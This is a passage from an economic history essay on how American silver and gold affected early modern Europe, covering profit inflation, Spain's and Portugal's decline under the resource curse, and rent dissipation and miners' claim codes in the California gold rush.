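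Hamilton illustrated the second and third steps with an employer whose goods sell for £100,000 at the start of the sixteenth century and £250,000 at the end. The first two columns are his figures. The third divides the end-of-century sums by 2.5 to remove inflation.

| | Start of the century | End of the century | End, in starting prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60,000 | 75,000 | 30,000 |
| Rent | 20,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
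| Profit | 20,000 | 125,000 | 50,000 |
| Total sales | 100,000 | 250,000 | 100,000 |

The employer sells the same goods but gains 30,000 in real terms at his workers' expense. John Maynard Keynes took up the idea in 1930, calling it "profit inflation", and judged it "surely worth while if we take a long view".

The historian John Nef attacked the argument in 1936. Hamilton's own figures showed that wages lagged further behind prices in France than in England between 1540 and 1640, yet English industry grew faster. Wages were also only one cost. Nef believed that timber and charcoal had become so expensive that manufacturers had to build large new furnaces that burned coal. In his view, they built bigger plants because of hardship rather than easy profit. He also asked who was buying the manufactures if English workers had really lost half their standard of living.

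David Felix made the most damaging criticism in 1956, developing a point of Nef's. Hamilton had compared wages with a general price level dominated by food. But if a clothmaker sells his cloth for 50 per cent more and pays his weavers 50 per cent more, his margin on their labour is unchanged, even if the price of bread has tripled and the weavers are going hungry. The right comparison is between wages and the prices of industrial goods, and when Felix made it, most of the profit inflation disappeared.

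Munro repeated the comparison with better data. The table gives the purchasing power of a building craftsman's pay, with 1501–10 as 100.

| Region | Against all consumer goods, lowest point | Against industrial goods |
|---|---|---|
| Southern England | 39 (1631–35) | fell to 69 (1616–20) |
| Brabant | 70 (1646–50) | rose to 186 (1561–65), still about 124 in the 1640s |
| Spain | 87 (1596–1600) | no index available |

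English employers may have gained more than Nef and Felix allowed. Measured against a wider selection of industrial goods, English wages fell to a low of 62 instead of 69. Around Antwerp, however, wages rose much faster than industrial prices. Brabant's industry was still more advanced than England's and grew faster for most of the sixteenth century, until the Dutch revolt against Spain, although by Hamilton's reasoning it should have withered. Munro suspects that strong guilds helped Antwerp's craftsmen win higher pay.

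He also questions the fourth step, because when labour gets cheaper an employer has a reason to hire more people rather than buy machines. Nef's alternative is no more convincing, since in Munro's price series charcoal prices did not rise markedly relative to coal prices until after the 1640s.

All this evidence comes from masons and carpenters. Employers in many other trades paid by the piece and left no comparable records, and nobody has the accounts to compare wages, materials and selling prices industry by industry. Such accounts seem unlikely to support Hamilton's fifth step, though, unless Antwerp's weavers fared very differently from its builders. Employers in some English trades may well have received a windfall at their workers' expense, but there is little evidence that this windfall built modern industry.

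### Wages, rents and interest

English wage earners lost badly whichever theory is right. A master mason in southern England earned sixpence a day in the first decade of the sixteenth century and 17 pence by the late 1640s, but consumer prices had risen nearly sevenfold, so a day's pay bought about 41 per cent as much as before. But most people didn't live by wages alone. A family that grew its own grain lost nothing when grain became expensive, and might have some to sell.

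How landlords fared depended on their contracts. On two English private estates, rents for new tenancies rose eight- to tenfold between the 1510s and the 1650s, outpacing inflation. On Crown land, rents for new tenancies had risen only 2.9-fold by the first decade of the seventeenth century, while consumer prices had risen about 4.4-fold, so new tenants paid about a third less in real terms than their predecessors. Near Antwerp, rents on reclaimed land rose almost tenfold between 1510 and 1630, although leases fixed them for five to ten years at a time.

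Ricardo argued that population growth raises rents on the best land, which explains why landlords who could renegotiate did so well. As the population grew, they could have charged more even without inflation. Where a contract prevented them from raising the rent, inflation reduced its real value. A landowner could therefore gain from new tenants while losing on older leases in the same year.

Borrowers also gained. Short-term public loans in Antwerp cost about 20 per cent a year in 1511 and 10 per cent in 1550, although the rate was back at 14 per cent by 1555. Lenders seldom adjusted for inflation, so the real cost was lower still, but only by a percentage point or two in a typical year. The halving of the quoted rate was a much bigger benefit, and it went to new borrowers. People who had already agreed to pay 20 per cent for years ahead had to wait or renegotiate. Munro thinks cheaper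 capital helped industrialists more than cheaper land did, and that both mattered more than any gain from wages.

### Dear bread and cheap servants

Rich and poor households also faced different rates of inflation, because they bought different things. *Prices and Real Inequality in Europe since 1500* (Hoffman, Jacks and colleagues, 2000) reports that in England in 1688, the poorest 40 per cent of families spent about 60 per cent of their budget on food and drink, while the top fifth spent under 32 per cent. Wealthy families spent much more on servants, whose pay lagged behind the price of bread, so they benefited from the same lag that hurt wage earners such as masons. Many also owned their houses, so rising rents did not hurt them.

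Between 1500 and 1650 the cost of living for England's top income groups fell by about 20 per cent relative to that of workers and the poor. If the money incomes of a rich family and a poor family both tripled, while the poor family's living costs quadrupled and the rich family's rose 3.2-fold, the poor family would keep 75 per cent of its old purchasing power and the rich family 94 per cent. The ratio of the rich family's purchasing power to the poor family's would rise by a quarter, but a historian who looked only at money incomes would find no change in inequality.

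Judging by land rents, money incomes probably diverged as well. In England, the Paris region and the western Netherlands, a farm labourer in the early seventeenth century had to work many more days to rent a hectare than one a century earlier. Hoffman and colleagues call their estimates tentative because they have few prices for luxuries and have to guess how much housing the rich owned. In England, the shift in relative prices reversed after 1650, and by 1750 the poor had made up their earlier losses from living costs.

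Hoffman and colleagues name population growth as the main cause of these shifts. An increase in money alone would eventually raise the price of bread, the wages of servants and the rent of land in the same proportion, leaving rich and poor where they started except for what they had gained or lost along the way. The lasting change in what a day's work could buy therefore needs another cause, and the obvious one is a growing population on a fixed amount of land. Silver itself transferred wealth through timing and fixed contracts. Early spenders gained at the expense of late ones, debtors at the expense of creditors, and tenants with old leases at the expense of their landlords.

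### Whether new money raised output

Silver may also have created some real wealth. If sellers are slow to raise prices, extra spending first brings them more orders, which they can meet by producing more. In the equation of exchange, the money supply (M) rises, prices (P) lag, and real output (Y) increases for a while.

This is hard to test because a booming economy also attracts money. The economic historian Nuno Palma (2019) addressed the problem by using changes in American mining output, which depended heavily on chance discoveries of ore, and following European output and prices over the next twelve years. Melitz and Edo report that prices began to respond only after about seven years, and Palma concluded that output rose as well. Melitz and Edo caution that his mining figures cover only officially registered metal and omit the large amount that smugglers carried.

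Brzezinski and colleagues (2019) studied the reverse case, in which silver that Spain expected never arrived. Chen and colleagues estimate that storms and pirates took between 4 and 5 per cent of American output. Salvagers usually needed about a year to recover what they could. Spanish merchants bore the loss first, and the shortage then spread abroad through trade. Brzezinski and colleagues found that Spanish output fell after wrecks. Hurricanes off Florida did not depend on the state of Spanish textile workshops, so these falls are good evidence that the missing silver reduced output. However, a wreck not only shrank the money supply but also made the cargo's owners poorer and less able to lend. A merchant who had lost a fortune at sea would probably have cut his orders even if coins had been plentiful.

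## Why the first receiver of silver fell behind

Spain was among the richest countries in Europe around 1500, and its economy grew for much of the sixteenth century. By the eighteenth century it was one of the poorest in western Europe. This decline is puzzling if losing a cargo of silver hurt the Spanish economy, because centuries of plentiful silver should then have made Spain rich. The pamphleteer Martín González de Cellorigo was already blaming the treasure in 1600, writing that Spain had set her eyes so firmly on the Indies "that she has forsaken the care of her own kingdoms".

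His complaint is an early version of the resource curse, the claim that resource wealth can leave a country poorer or worse governed in the long run. Economists explain it in two ways. The first is Dutch disease, named after the effect of natural gas on the Netherlands in the 1970s, in which a resource boom raises a country's prices and wages and its other export industries decline. The second is the political resource curse, in which resource income makes a ruler less dependent on taxpayers and so weakens the checks on him.

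The damage to Spanish industry and the Crown's reduced need for parliament could each have occurred without the other. If private merchants had owned all the silver, high wages could still have put Spanish clothmakers out of business. If the Crown had taken all of it and spent it on soldiers in Flanders, Spanish wages might hardly have moved, but the king would have needed his parliament less.

### How a silver boom undercuts exporters

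A hypothetical Spanish clothmaker sells a bolt of cloth for 100, pays 60 in wages and 30 for wool, and keeps 10. Then silver arrives, and its owners spend it on cloth, houses and servants. Merchants can import more cloth from Flanders, so its price stays near 100. They can't import houses, so builders charge more and offer higher wages to attract workers. If wages rise by a quarter, the clothmaker's costs reach 105. He can't raise his price, because his customers would buy Flemish cloth, so he closes. His weavers find work on building sites or in wealthy households, and Spain uses silver to import the cloth they used to make.

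The decline in weaving need not harm the country, since with more silver it can afford to make less cloth and buy more. Drelichman and Voth (2008) point out in *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain* that the process should also reverse when the silver runs out. Wages fall, weaving becomes profitable again, and the weavers return to it. Dutch disease therefore cannot explain a long decline unless something prevents the recovery.

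One obstacle to recovery is lost skill. If weavers improve by weaving, and Spain stops for thirty years while England continues, Spanish cloth will be worse or more expensive even after wages have fallen back.

Another explanation is that people overestimated how long the boom would last. Drelichman (2003), in *The Curse of Moctezuma*, models households that spend according to the wealth they expect to have over time. For example, a family that earns 100 a year and receives another 20 in silver might borrow 10 a year and spend 130 because it expects the silver to increase. If the silver stops after ten years, the family owes at least 100. At 5 per cent interest, it has at most 95 a year left to spend, which is less than before the boom.

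### Spanish prices

Drelichman tested the first part of this story by comparing the prices of goods that Spain traded with other countries, such as wheat, with those of goods it did not, such as fresh meat. Dutch disease should make traded goods cheaper relative to the others. He took the prices from Earl Hamilton's collection, which covers 158 goods in four regions, and weighted the goods using the 1546 accounts of Queen Joanna's household, which contain 3,583 entries. He then used a statistical model to estimate when lasting shifts in relative prices occurred, so he did not have to choose the dates himself.

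| Region | Period of the shift | Fall in the relative price of traded goods |
|---|---|---|
| New Castile | 1550 to 1580 | 11% |
| Old Castile | 1547 to the 1570s or 1580s | 4.8% |
| Valencia | 1554 to 1577 | 14.2% |

The shifts began soon after miners started work at Potosí and Zacatecas and ended around the time of the Crown's bankruptcies of 1575 and 1579. Drelichman thinks the bankruptcies made people realise they were less wealthy than they had assumed. Spain's population was fairly stable in these decades and the Crown did not debase its silver coins, so other explanations are less likely.

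However, too few prices survive from Andalusia, where the silver landed and the effect should have been strongest, to test it there. The shift in Old Castile is small compared with ordinary price fluctuations. The baskets are also mostly food, and the only usable textile series is for linen in Old Castile. The results therefore support the theory's prediction about relative prices, but they do not show that wages squeezed clothmakers. *Treasure, competitiveness, and institutions* (Bonfatti, Brzezinski and colleagues, 2021) describes a project to collect prices city by city, including in Andalusia, for a better test.

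Spain's exports collapsed. Around 1570, 66 ships a year carried 17,000 sacks of wool out of the northern port of Santander. By 1622 this had fallen to 11 ships and 605 sacks (Charotti, Palma and Pereira dos Santos, 2022, *American treasure and the decline of Spain*). Burgos, the centre of the wool trade, shrank from 20,000 inhabitants in 1575 to 3,000 in 1646. But most of this happened after the shift in relative prices had ended. Spain was also at war for much of the period in the Low Countries, whose weavers were major buyers of its wool. High Spanish prices may have started the decline, but they can hardly explain all of it.

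### A Spain that received silver later

Measuring the total effect of the treasure requires knowing how Spain would have developed without it. Charotti and colleagues estimate this using synthetic control. They look for a weighted average of other countries that closely matches Spain before the silver arrived, then follow the same average afterwards. Any gap that opens between Spain and that average is their estimate of the effect.

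Synthetic Spain is a weighted average of other countries, chosen to match Spain from 1400 to 1500 and then followed until 1750. For income per head, the best match is 73 per cent England, 12 per cent Sweden, 9 per cent Italy and 6 per cent France. If every country's income is set at 100 in 1500, and England later stands at 110, Sweden and France at 100 and Italy at 90, then synthetic Spain stands at 106.4. If the real Spain stands at 120 in the same year, the estimated effect is 13.6 points.

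By 1600, Spain's income per head was close to 40 per cent above that of "synthetic Spain", an estimate of how the country would have developed had it not been the first to receive the silver. By 1750 it was 40 per cent below. Spanish prices, measured in silver, were up to 200 per cent higher than the estimate by the middle of the seventeenth century, but this gap had closed by 1750. The average gaps in income and output are much smaller than these extremes.

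| | Average, 1550–1600 | Average during the decline | Average, 1500–1750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | +12% | −17% (1650–1750) | −8% |
| Total output | +12% | −32% (1600–1750) | −18% |

In the abstract of an October 2025 revision, Charotti and colleagues keep the figure for 1750 but no longer give one for 1600.

Some of the percentages may also exaggerate the gaps. The graphs show differences in index points, with 1500 as 100. If the percentages were read straight from the graphs, a Spain at 100 and a synthetic Spain at 140 would count as a 40 per cent gap, although Spain would be only 29 per cent poorer.

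England, France, Italy and Sweden all received American metal after it had passed through Spanish hands, so synthetic Spain represents a Spain that got its silver later, through trade. If silver had raised incomes in all the other countries by 20 per cent and left Spain's unchanged, Spain would have fallen behind synthetic Spain without losing anything. The study is therefore evidence that getting silver first was worse than getting it later through trade, but it can't show whether Spain would have been richer if nobody had ever found Potosí.

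### Doubts about the estimate

England makes up almost three quarters of the synthetic Spain used to compare income per head, and English incomes began to grow steadily in the middle of the seventeenth century. Much of the gap in 1750 therefore reflects England's success. When Charotti and colleagues leave England out, the result for income per head keeps the same general pattern but becomes more erratic, and the result for total output no longer holds. A close match in the fifteenth century is a weak reason to expect Spain would have followed England for the next 250 years.

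Campos (2023) raised three further problems in *Discussion*, a seminar response at the Bank of Spain. The first is that silver was not the only change after 1492, since Europeans also acquired new crops, such as the potato, and Spain acquired colonies. A study of the effect of potatoes or colonisation on Spain could use the same calculation and get the same answer. The unusual rise in Spanish prices points to silver, but Campos notes that prices also tend to rise when a country becomes richer for other reasons.

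His second objection is that the method assumes a sudden change, whereas silver arrived gradually and in varying amounts. Charotti and colleagues date the change to 1500 in case people had anticipated the treasure, and get similar results with 1530, but large silver shipments came later than both dates.

Third, the comparison countries received different amounts of silver, so the estimate depends on which of them carry the most weight. If silver lowered Spain's income by 40 points and England received a fifth as much silver, England would lose 8 points. A synthetic Spain made entirely of England would then give an estimated effect of 32 instead of 40. If Sweden received a tenth as much silver as Spain, a synthetic Spain made entirely of Sweden would give 36. This example assumes that twice as much silver does twice as much damage, which may be wrong.

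Over such a long period, other events also hurt Spain in particular. Plague struck in 1597–1602 and again in 1647–52. Between 1609 and 1614 the Crown expelled the Moriscos, the descendants of Spain's Muslims, and Valencia alone lost some 30,000 families, about a third of its population. A synthetic control estimate includes the damage from such events in the effect of silver, unless they hurt the comparison countries equally. Silver may have caused some of Spain's troubles, as it partly caused its wars, but this is hard to argue for the plague.

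The price result is also hard to reconcile with John Munro's figures, in which silver prices rose slightly more in England than in Spain from the start of the sixteenth century to the late 1640s. Charotti and colleagues use different price series, and France and Sweden together make up 60 per cent of their synthetic Spain for prices, so the two sets of figures need not conflict. The 200 per cent figure still looks less secure than the general finding that Spain first grew quickly and later fell behind.

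### Brazilian gold and Portugal

Portugal is a second case. Prospectors found gold in its colony of Brazil around 1694, and output peaked at about 14 tonnes a year around 1750. In *The Cross of Gold*, Kedrosky and Palma (2025) estimate that by 1800 Portugal's income per head was 40 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. They also use synthetic control, and again they in effect compare Portugal with a country that received the gold later.

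The evidence for Dutch disease is stronger in Portugal than in Spain. Goods that Portugal did not trade abroad, such as meat, eggs and charcoal, became over 30 per cent more expensive relative to traded goods such as wheat, wine and linen. Yearly imports from England rose from £355,000 around 1700 to £1.3 million in the late 1750s, while exports to England fell from £387,000 in 1720 to £257,000. In 1680 Portuguese clothmakers supplied Portugal and Brazil, and even sold to Castile. By 1769 Portugal had just 15 factories, four of which made textiles.

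Wine was an exception. Portuguese growers exported more of it despite the same rising costs as everyone else. Port had no close substitute, and under a treaty of 1703 England taxed Portuguese wine a third less than French wine, so growers could charge more without losing customers.

The two studies do not independently confirm each other. Nuno Palma is an author of both, England, France and Italy are comparison countries in both, and Spain is also a comparison country for Portugal. Portugal also had misfortunes of its own, including the earthquake that destroyed much of Lisbon in 1755.

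Until 1759, around 20,000 students attended Portuguese schools below university level. The Marquis of Pombal, who governed Portugal as the king's chief minister from about 1755 to 1777, expelled the Jesuits and reorganised education. The number of students fell and did not recover until the 1930s. Kedrosky and Palma treat this as part of the political resource curse. Portugal's parliament, the Cortes, did not meet in the eighteenth century because the Crown had gold and no longer needed to negotiate taxes. That may explain why nobody could stop Pombal, but not why he made these changes.

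### Borrowing first and asking later

The political explanation for why Spain fell behind also involves the Cortes of Castile, the parliament whose consent the Crown needed for new taxes. By the sixteenth century, only 18 cities had full voting rights in the Cortes. They could have demanded control over spending in return for their money, much as the English Parliament eventually did, but Drelichman and Voth argue that treasure allowed the Crown to avoid such a bargain.

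An early example came in 1519, when Charles V needed a fleet to take him to claim the crown of the Holy Roman Empire. The Cortes approved a special tax, but the cities disowned their representatives and revolted, and he could not collect it. He paid for the fleet with gold plundered from the Aztecs instead.

Even at its peak in 1587–89, silver supplied only 29 per cent of the Crown's revenue, about the share that Indonesia's government got from oil and gas in the early 2000s. Silver mattered more than this share suggests because it made bankers willing to lend. The Crown received it every year without needing anyone's permission, so bankers could expect the Crown to repay at least part of its debt. The king could therefore borrow to start a war and leave the Cortes to deal with the debt afterwards.

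By 1575 Philip II could not service his debts, and he suspended payments. He then asked the Cortes to triple the yield of the main sales tax. While the cities resisted, Spanish regiments in Flanders that had gone unpaid for over a year sacked the loyal city of Antwerp. The sack turned the Flemish against Spain and spread the revolt. The Cortes gave in and doubled the tax, but got very little in return. Refusing would have put the war at risk and prolonged a default that hurt wealthy citizens who had lent to the Crown.

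Drelichman and Voth doubt that Philip could have borrowed enough against future taxes without silver. Henry VIII of England never managed to borrow more than twice his yearly revenue without security, and neither did Charles V before silver began arriving in large amounts. By 1598 Spain's long-term debt was seven times its yearly revenue. These figures are not quite comparable, since particular taxes guaranteed the Spanish bonds, but bankers accepted those bonds as security for short-term loans that they expected the crown to repay with silver.

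The timing fits the theory less well after 1588, when the defeat of the Armada, Philip's invasion fleet, cost Castile a full year's revenue. Silver was near its peak, yet the Cortes attached conditions to the new taxes it granted. The cities were to collect the money, and a commission they dominated was to hold the king to the agreement. In practice the commission could not stop him from spending the money as he liked. From the 1620s the Crown filled it with its own men, and after 1663 the Cortes met only for ceremonies. By then the Crown's silver revenue had been falling for decades, so it should have needed the Cortes more. Drelichman and Voth reply that political arrangements created by silver outlasted it. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test.

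### Were Iberian institutions already weaker?

Drelichman and Voth reproduce figures for 1965 to 1990 in which countries with weak institutions grew more slowly the more raw materials they exported. There was no such relationship among countries with reliable courts and limits on government. If the same applied in the sixteenth century, the effect of silver on Spain depended largely on what its institutions were like before the silver came.

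The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued in 2005 that Spain's political institutions were already worse than those of England and the Netherlands before the silver arrived. In their account, Atlantic trade enriched merchants in countries where the king was weak enough for them to gain political power, which they used to protect property and limit the Crown further. Spanish and Portuguese kings were more absolute from the start and kept control of the trade, so their merchants never gained that kind of power. On this view, Spain would probably have fallen behind even without silver.

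Henriques and Palma, in *Comparative European Institutions and the Little Divergence, 1385-1800*, compare how often parliaments met, how often and how heavily rulers levied extraordinary taxes, how much they debased their coins, and how much extra interest they paid on public debt. They find no evidence that Iberian institutions were worse before the English Civil War began in 1642. Iberian rulers borrowed more cheaply than English ones until the later seventeenth century. England also had large debasements in the sixteenth century, while Spain and Portugal had none.

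Some of this evidence is less favourable to Spain than it looks. If silver reassured the bankers, as Drelichman and Voth argue, low interest rates after 1550 may reflect silver from American mines rather than a king who respected limits on his power. A king with silver also has less reason to debase his coins. Counting parliaments does not show how much power they had. The Cortes that met in 1576 counts in Spain's favour, although it eventually granted most of what Philip wanted.

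Castile's record before the silver arrived is a fairer test, and it is mixed. Its kings had taken power from the nobles and could dismiss senior judges at will, but they still had to ask the cities for taxes. This gives some support to Acemoglu and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the later decline was inevitable. Both sides agree that by the eighteenth century Spain and Portugal had weaker checks on their rulers than England did. The most likely explanation is that silver helped the king defeat a parliament that had been reasonably strong but had never controlled how he spent his money.

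### Gains in England, the Netherlands and China

Spain admitted foreign cloth free of duty from 1548 and imported more cloth than it exported until the nineteenth century, giving other countries a market for their exports. In 1675 the writer Alfonso Núñez de Castro saw this as a triumph. He wrote that London, Holland and Florence could make all the fine fabrics they liked, so long as Madrid could enjoy them, "for all the world serves her and she serves nobody".

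England and the Netherlands benefited most in Europe, according to Arroyo Abad and Palma, who point to lower transaction costs and stronger public finances. When coins are scarce, a weaver may have to accept payment in goods or wait months for his money. With more coins in circulation, he can sell to strangers and buy wool straight away, and the government can collect taxes in cash more easily. English and Dutch merchants had to give up cloth and other goods to get the silver, but their countries gained larger markets and more money to trade with, and they kept the industries that earned it.

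Much of the silver travelled on to China, where people used it as money and valued it more highly relative to other goods than Europeans did. The economic historians Dennis Flynn and Arturo Giráldez trace the birth of globalisation to this trade. If an ounce of gold costs twelve ounces of silver in Europe and six in China, a merchant who takes twelve ounces of silver to China can buy two ounces of gold, worth 24 ounces of silver in Europe. Each shipment narrows the price difference by making silver a little more plentiful in China, but merchants who can make the voyage profit for as long as the difference lasts.

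Chinese users of silver gained a currency, but they had to work to produce the goods they traded for it. Their demand also slowed silver's fall in value. If all the silver had stayed in Europe, each bar would have been worth less to the miners who dug it up and to the Spanish Crown, which taxed them.

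## Open access and the California gold rush

In California in 1848, nobody could keep a stranger off the gold, whereas a silver miner in Spanish America held a recognised claim to his vein. The gold lay in streams on public land that the federal government could not guard. Its soldiers earned $7 a month, and in October the army's paymaster reported that no one was allowed ashore from the five warships in port at Monterey because sailors deserted as soon as they landed.

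John Sutter tried to charge miners for digging near his sawmill. He had promised local Native people $200 a year in goods to respect his property there, and based on this agreement, he and Marshall asked miners for up to half of what they found. Umbeck's *The California Gold Rush* (1977) reports that they later settled for a third, then gave up that summer when a party from Oregon refused to pay. Umbeck, an economist, saw the rush as a rare chance to observe what people do with a valuable resource when no working law determines who owns it.

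### How newcomers use up the rent

Rent dissipation is the loss of rent through the effort and money that rivals spend competing for it. Umbeck takes his model of this process from the economist Steven Cheung and presents it as a diagram, but a numerical example is easier to follow. Suppose the miners in a valley together dig up 20L − 0.1L² dollars' worth of gold a day, where L is the number of miners. A man on his own would make almost $20 a day. Each additional man lowers everyone's daily take by ten cents, because the good spots fill up and people get in each other's way. Anyone can earn $2 a day elsewhere, so the daily rent is the value of the valley's gold minus $2 per miner.

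| Miners | Gold per day ($) | Gold per miner ($) | Rent ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 | 19 | 170 |
| 90 | 990 | 11 | 810 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 800 |
| 150 | 750 | 5 | 450 |
| 180 | 360 | 2 | 0 |

A sole owner would hire men at $2 a day as long as each additional man added more than $2 of gold. The 90th adds $2.10 and the 91st only $1.90, so the owner stops at 90, pays $180 in wages and keeps $810.

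Without an owner, men keep arriving. If 100 are already digging, the next one makes $9.90 a day, almost five times what he could earn elsewhere. Yet the valley's total output falls by ten cents, so everything he makes comes at the expense of the others. Newcomers stop arriving only when there are 180 miners making $2 each, which leaves no rent. The valley yields $630 a day less than it did under the sole owner, and the 90 extra men give up $180 a day they could have earned elsewhere, which together account for the missing $810.

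Arriving early is still profitable. A man who digs for 50 days while only 100 men are in the valley makes $500, compared with the $100 he would have made at home. He keeps the extra $400 even if the valley is worthless to everyone a year later.

The cost of the journey can also use up the rent. If getting to the valley costs the equivalent of $3 for every day a man works there, people stop coming when the daily take falls to $5, at 150 miners. The valley's rent of $450 a day then equals their travel costs. Some of it becomes profit for shipowners and mule dealers, and the rest covers the cost of ships, mules and months of lost work. Too many people may also come if rumours exaggerate the gold. If 190 men arrive, each makes $1 a day, and together they are $190 a day worse off than if they had stayed at home.

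Miners' luck also varied widely, which averages don't show. Louise Clappe, who wrote letters from the Feather River diggings in 1851 and 1852, called gold mining "Nature's great lottery scheme". If one miner in twenty makes $21 a day and the other nineteen make $1 each, the average is $2, but newspapers will write about the miner who makes $21.

### What miners earned

If the model is right, miners' earnings should have fallen towards what they could earn in other work. *A Golden State* (Rawls and Orsi, 1999), a collection of essays on the rush, gives estimates of average daily earnings in the mines. *Wages in California during the Gold Rush* (Margo, 2000) reconstructs the daily pay of ordinary labourers outside the mines from army fort payrolls.

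| Year | Miner, per day ($) | Labourer, per day ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 1848 | 20 | 4.00 (June to December) |
| 1849 | 16 | 7.17 |
| 1850 | 10 | 4.20 |
| 1851 | 8 or less | 3.48 |
| 1853 | 5 | 3.00 |
| 1856–60 | 3 | 2.32 to 2.62 |

The gap shrank from $16 to less than a dollar. Over a whole year, the average miner may have earned less than a labourer, because in the northern diggings rain and snow usually stopped work from late November to July.

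The later rows are weaker evidence than the earlier ones. Until about 1850, a miner's "wages" meant whatever he made in a day's digging, whether he worked for himself or not. After that, more and more miners worked for companies, which would have paid roughly what other employers paid even if the model was wrong. This problem does not affect the large fall from 1848 to 1850.

Earnings could also have fallen because the gold was running out. Output figures help separate this cause from crowding. About 6,000 miners had dug $10 million of gold by the end of 1848, or roughly $1,700 each. Three years later, 100,000 miners were digging just over $80 million a year, or $800 each. California's total output was still rising every year, so crowding seems to explain the fall in earnings. The number of miners stopped growing from 1852, yet by 1859 output had fallen to $46.8 million. Exhausted deposits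 more likely explain that decline, although the race to dig had exhausted them sooner.

Unlike in the imaginary valley, total output did not shrink as more miners arrived, because they kept finding new valleys. Within six months of Marshall's discovery, the known goldfields covered more than 10,000 square miles.

Most of those who profited most from arriving early lived nearby. East Coast newspapers did not report the discovery until August 1848, and President Polk did not confirm it until December. By then, men from Oregon, Hawaii, Mexico and Chile were already digging. More than half of the 4,000 miners at work in the summer of 1848 were Native Californians, some working for themselves and others for white employers. Newly arrived white miners began driving them out the following year.

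### From holes to claims

At first, miners had no rules about land. Umbeck describes companies of men who travelled to the mines together and shared food and tools, but let each member keep what he dug. This gave a member who struck gold a reason to hide it and dig fast, and the others a reason to spy on him and crowd in. Observers saw four or five men working within a circle six feet across.

Two to four miners worked each cradle, a wooden box on rockers for washing dirt, and divided the gold equally, so nobody gained by racing his partners. The exception was nuggets of more than half an ounce, worth at least $8, which the finder kept. Umbeck argues that a man could easily pocket a nugget, and that letting him keep it was less trouble than watching him all day.

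Sharing did not keep out strangers, and tens of thousands arrived in 1849. One veteran recalled how his camp made its first rules. About a week after the first men arrived, two miners argued because their holes were too close together. A few days later, about fifty men met in the evening, elected a chairman, declared a district three miles long and two wide, and fixed the size of a claim. Other districts chose very different sizes. A man could hold ten feet square on one creek and thirty feet square at Nevada City.

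The code of Jackass Gulch was typical. A miner could hold one claim of up to 100 feet square by occupying it, and could buy others if two disinterested people certified the bill of sale. He had to post a notice on his claim and renew it every ten days until there was enough water to wash the dirt. After that, if he stayed away for five days without a good excuse, such as illness, he lost the claim. A jury of five settled disputes.

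Anyone could then take over the abandoned claim. Miners called this jumping, and the codes allowed it, though the word suggests theft. Jumping was the most common way to acquire a claim, according to Clay and Wright's chapter in Cole and Ostrom.

### Property or rules for a race

Umbeck reads the codes as contracts that created private property. In his theory, miners compare what they gain by excluding others with what it costs to negotiate and enforce an agreement. Suppose secure claims would add 150 to the value of a district's gold, and the meetings, measuring and guarding cost 100 plus half of that gain. The cost is 175, so the miners are better off moving upstream. If the gain rises to 400, the cost is 300, and a code is worth having. More valuable land attracts more determined thieves, which raises the cost of enforcement, so the prediction holds only if costs rise more slowly than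 gains.

In 1848, an unhappy miner could still move to an empty stream, and Umbeck found no agreement from that year that gave an individual exclusive rights to a piece of land. He collected nearly 200 such agreements from later years. He also offers evidence that miners treated their claims as property. They paid thousands of dollars for the richest ones and spent hundreds of thousands on ditches and sluices that might earn nothing for years. Congress offered them full legal title in 1866, but only four claims had gone through the process by the end of 1867. Gold output stayed between $17 million and $18.3 million a year from 1866 to 1871, with no apparent effect from the federal guarantee.

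Clay and Wright (2004), in *Order Without Law?*, reply that Umbeck overlooks the miners' race to find a small number of rich deposits. Most men dug a claim only until they knew whether it was any good. A miner defending his claim one day might be looking for another to jump a few days later, so he wanted rules that were fair to both sides. Clay and Wright conclude that the codes protected claim jumpers as much as claim holders, causing chronic insecurity and litigation.

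They collected 147 codes that miners wrote between 1849 and 1880, about 30 per cent of the total, and looked most closely at the 52 from 1850 to 1852.

| Provision | Codes that have it, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Limit on the size of a claim | 52 |
| Limit on the number of claims a miner could occupy | 47 |
| Requirement to work the claim | 42 |
| Permission to sell or transfer | 36 |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 24 |
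| Claims for companies | 12 |
| Extra claim or other bonus for the discoverer | 10 |
| Definition of abandonment | 4 |

The most common provisions in the mining codes restricted the claim holder. Nearly every code required him to keep working his claim, but very few defined what counted as stopping, which left much open to dispute. A man who returned to find a claim jumper in his hole had to prove both that he had been there first and that he had followed the work rules.

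Mining codes could quickly become stricter for claim holders. In December 1850, miners at Gold Mountain in Nevada County let holders leave their claims untouched until the following April. A year later, holders lost any claim they had not recorded by October, and they had to drive a stake of specified dimensions into the middle of each claim.

Clay and Wright also object to the word "contract", because a code bound every miner who later entered the district, whether or not he had agreed to it. Men without claims could usually attend the meetings and vote. Umbeck himself describes a river bar where newcomers outnumbered the original holders and voted to cut every claim to forty feet. The miners then chose plots in order of arrival until none were left, and a large crowd got none. He found only one case in which outsiders outnumbered the claim holders of a whole district, but holders elsewhere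 may have offered smaller claims to avoid such a vote.

Some of Umbeck's evidence fits either reading. A miner with a secure claim did not need a federal title, but neither did one who expected to exhaust or abandon his claim within a few months. The high prices are harder for Clay and Wright to explain, since nobody would pay thousands of dollars for a claim he expected to lose. Most likely, claims were fairly safe for miners who worked them every day. These miners could expect their neighbours to help them against a thief, but they could not safely leave for a month or stop a meeting from changing the rules.

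The codes also recovered little of the rent. In the imaginary valley, 90 claims would give each holder $11 a day, of which $9 would be rent. But if newcomers can vote to divide the same ground into 180 claims, everyone is back to $2 a day and the rent is gone. A code could stop men from spying on each other and fighting over a hole, but it limited the number of miners only if it kept claims large and turned people away. *Efficiency and/or Fairness?* argues that the codes aimed at broad participation but also reflected the growing advantages of working on a larger scale. That would explain why 12 of the early codes provided for companies.

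### Miners and everyone else

In *Migrating to Riches?*, Clay and Jones (2008) used individual records from the 1850 and 1852 censuses to study who went to California and how they fared. By the end of 1850, the census had counted 1.9 per cent of American-born men aged 20 to 40 in California. The true share was probably closer to 3.1 per cent, since some counties' records are lost and others are incomplete. Age, literacy and distance affected who went. Miners generally gained little or nothing, while people in other occupations made large gains.

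Total arrivals were as much as 50 per cent higher than the non-Indian population recorded in the 1852 census, so the census missed many people who had already left, some rich and some broke. People outside mining may also have started with more money or education, in which case their occupation would explain only part of how well they did.

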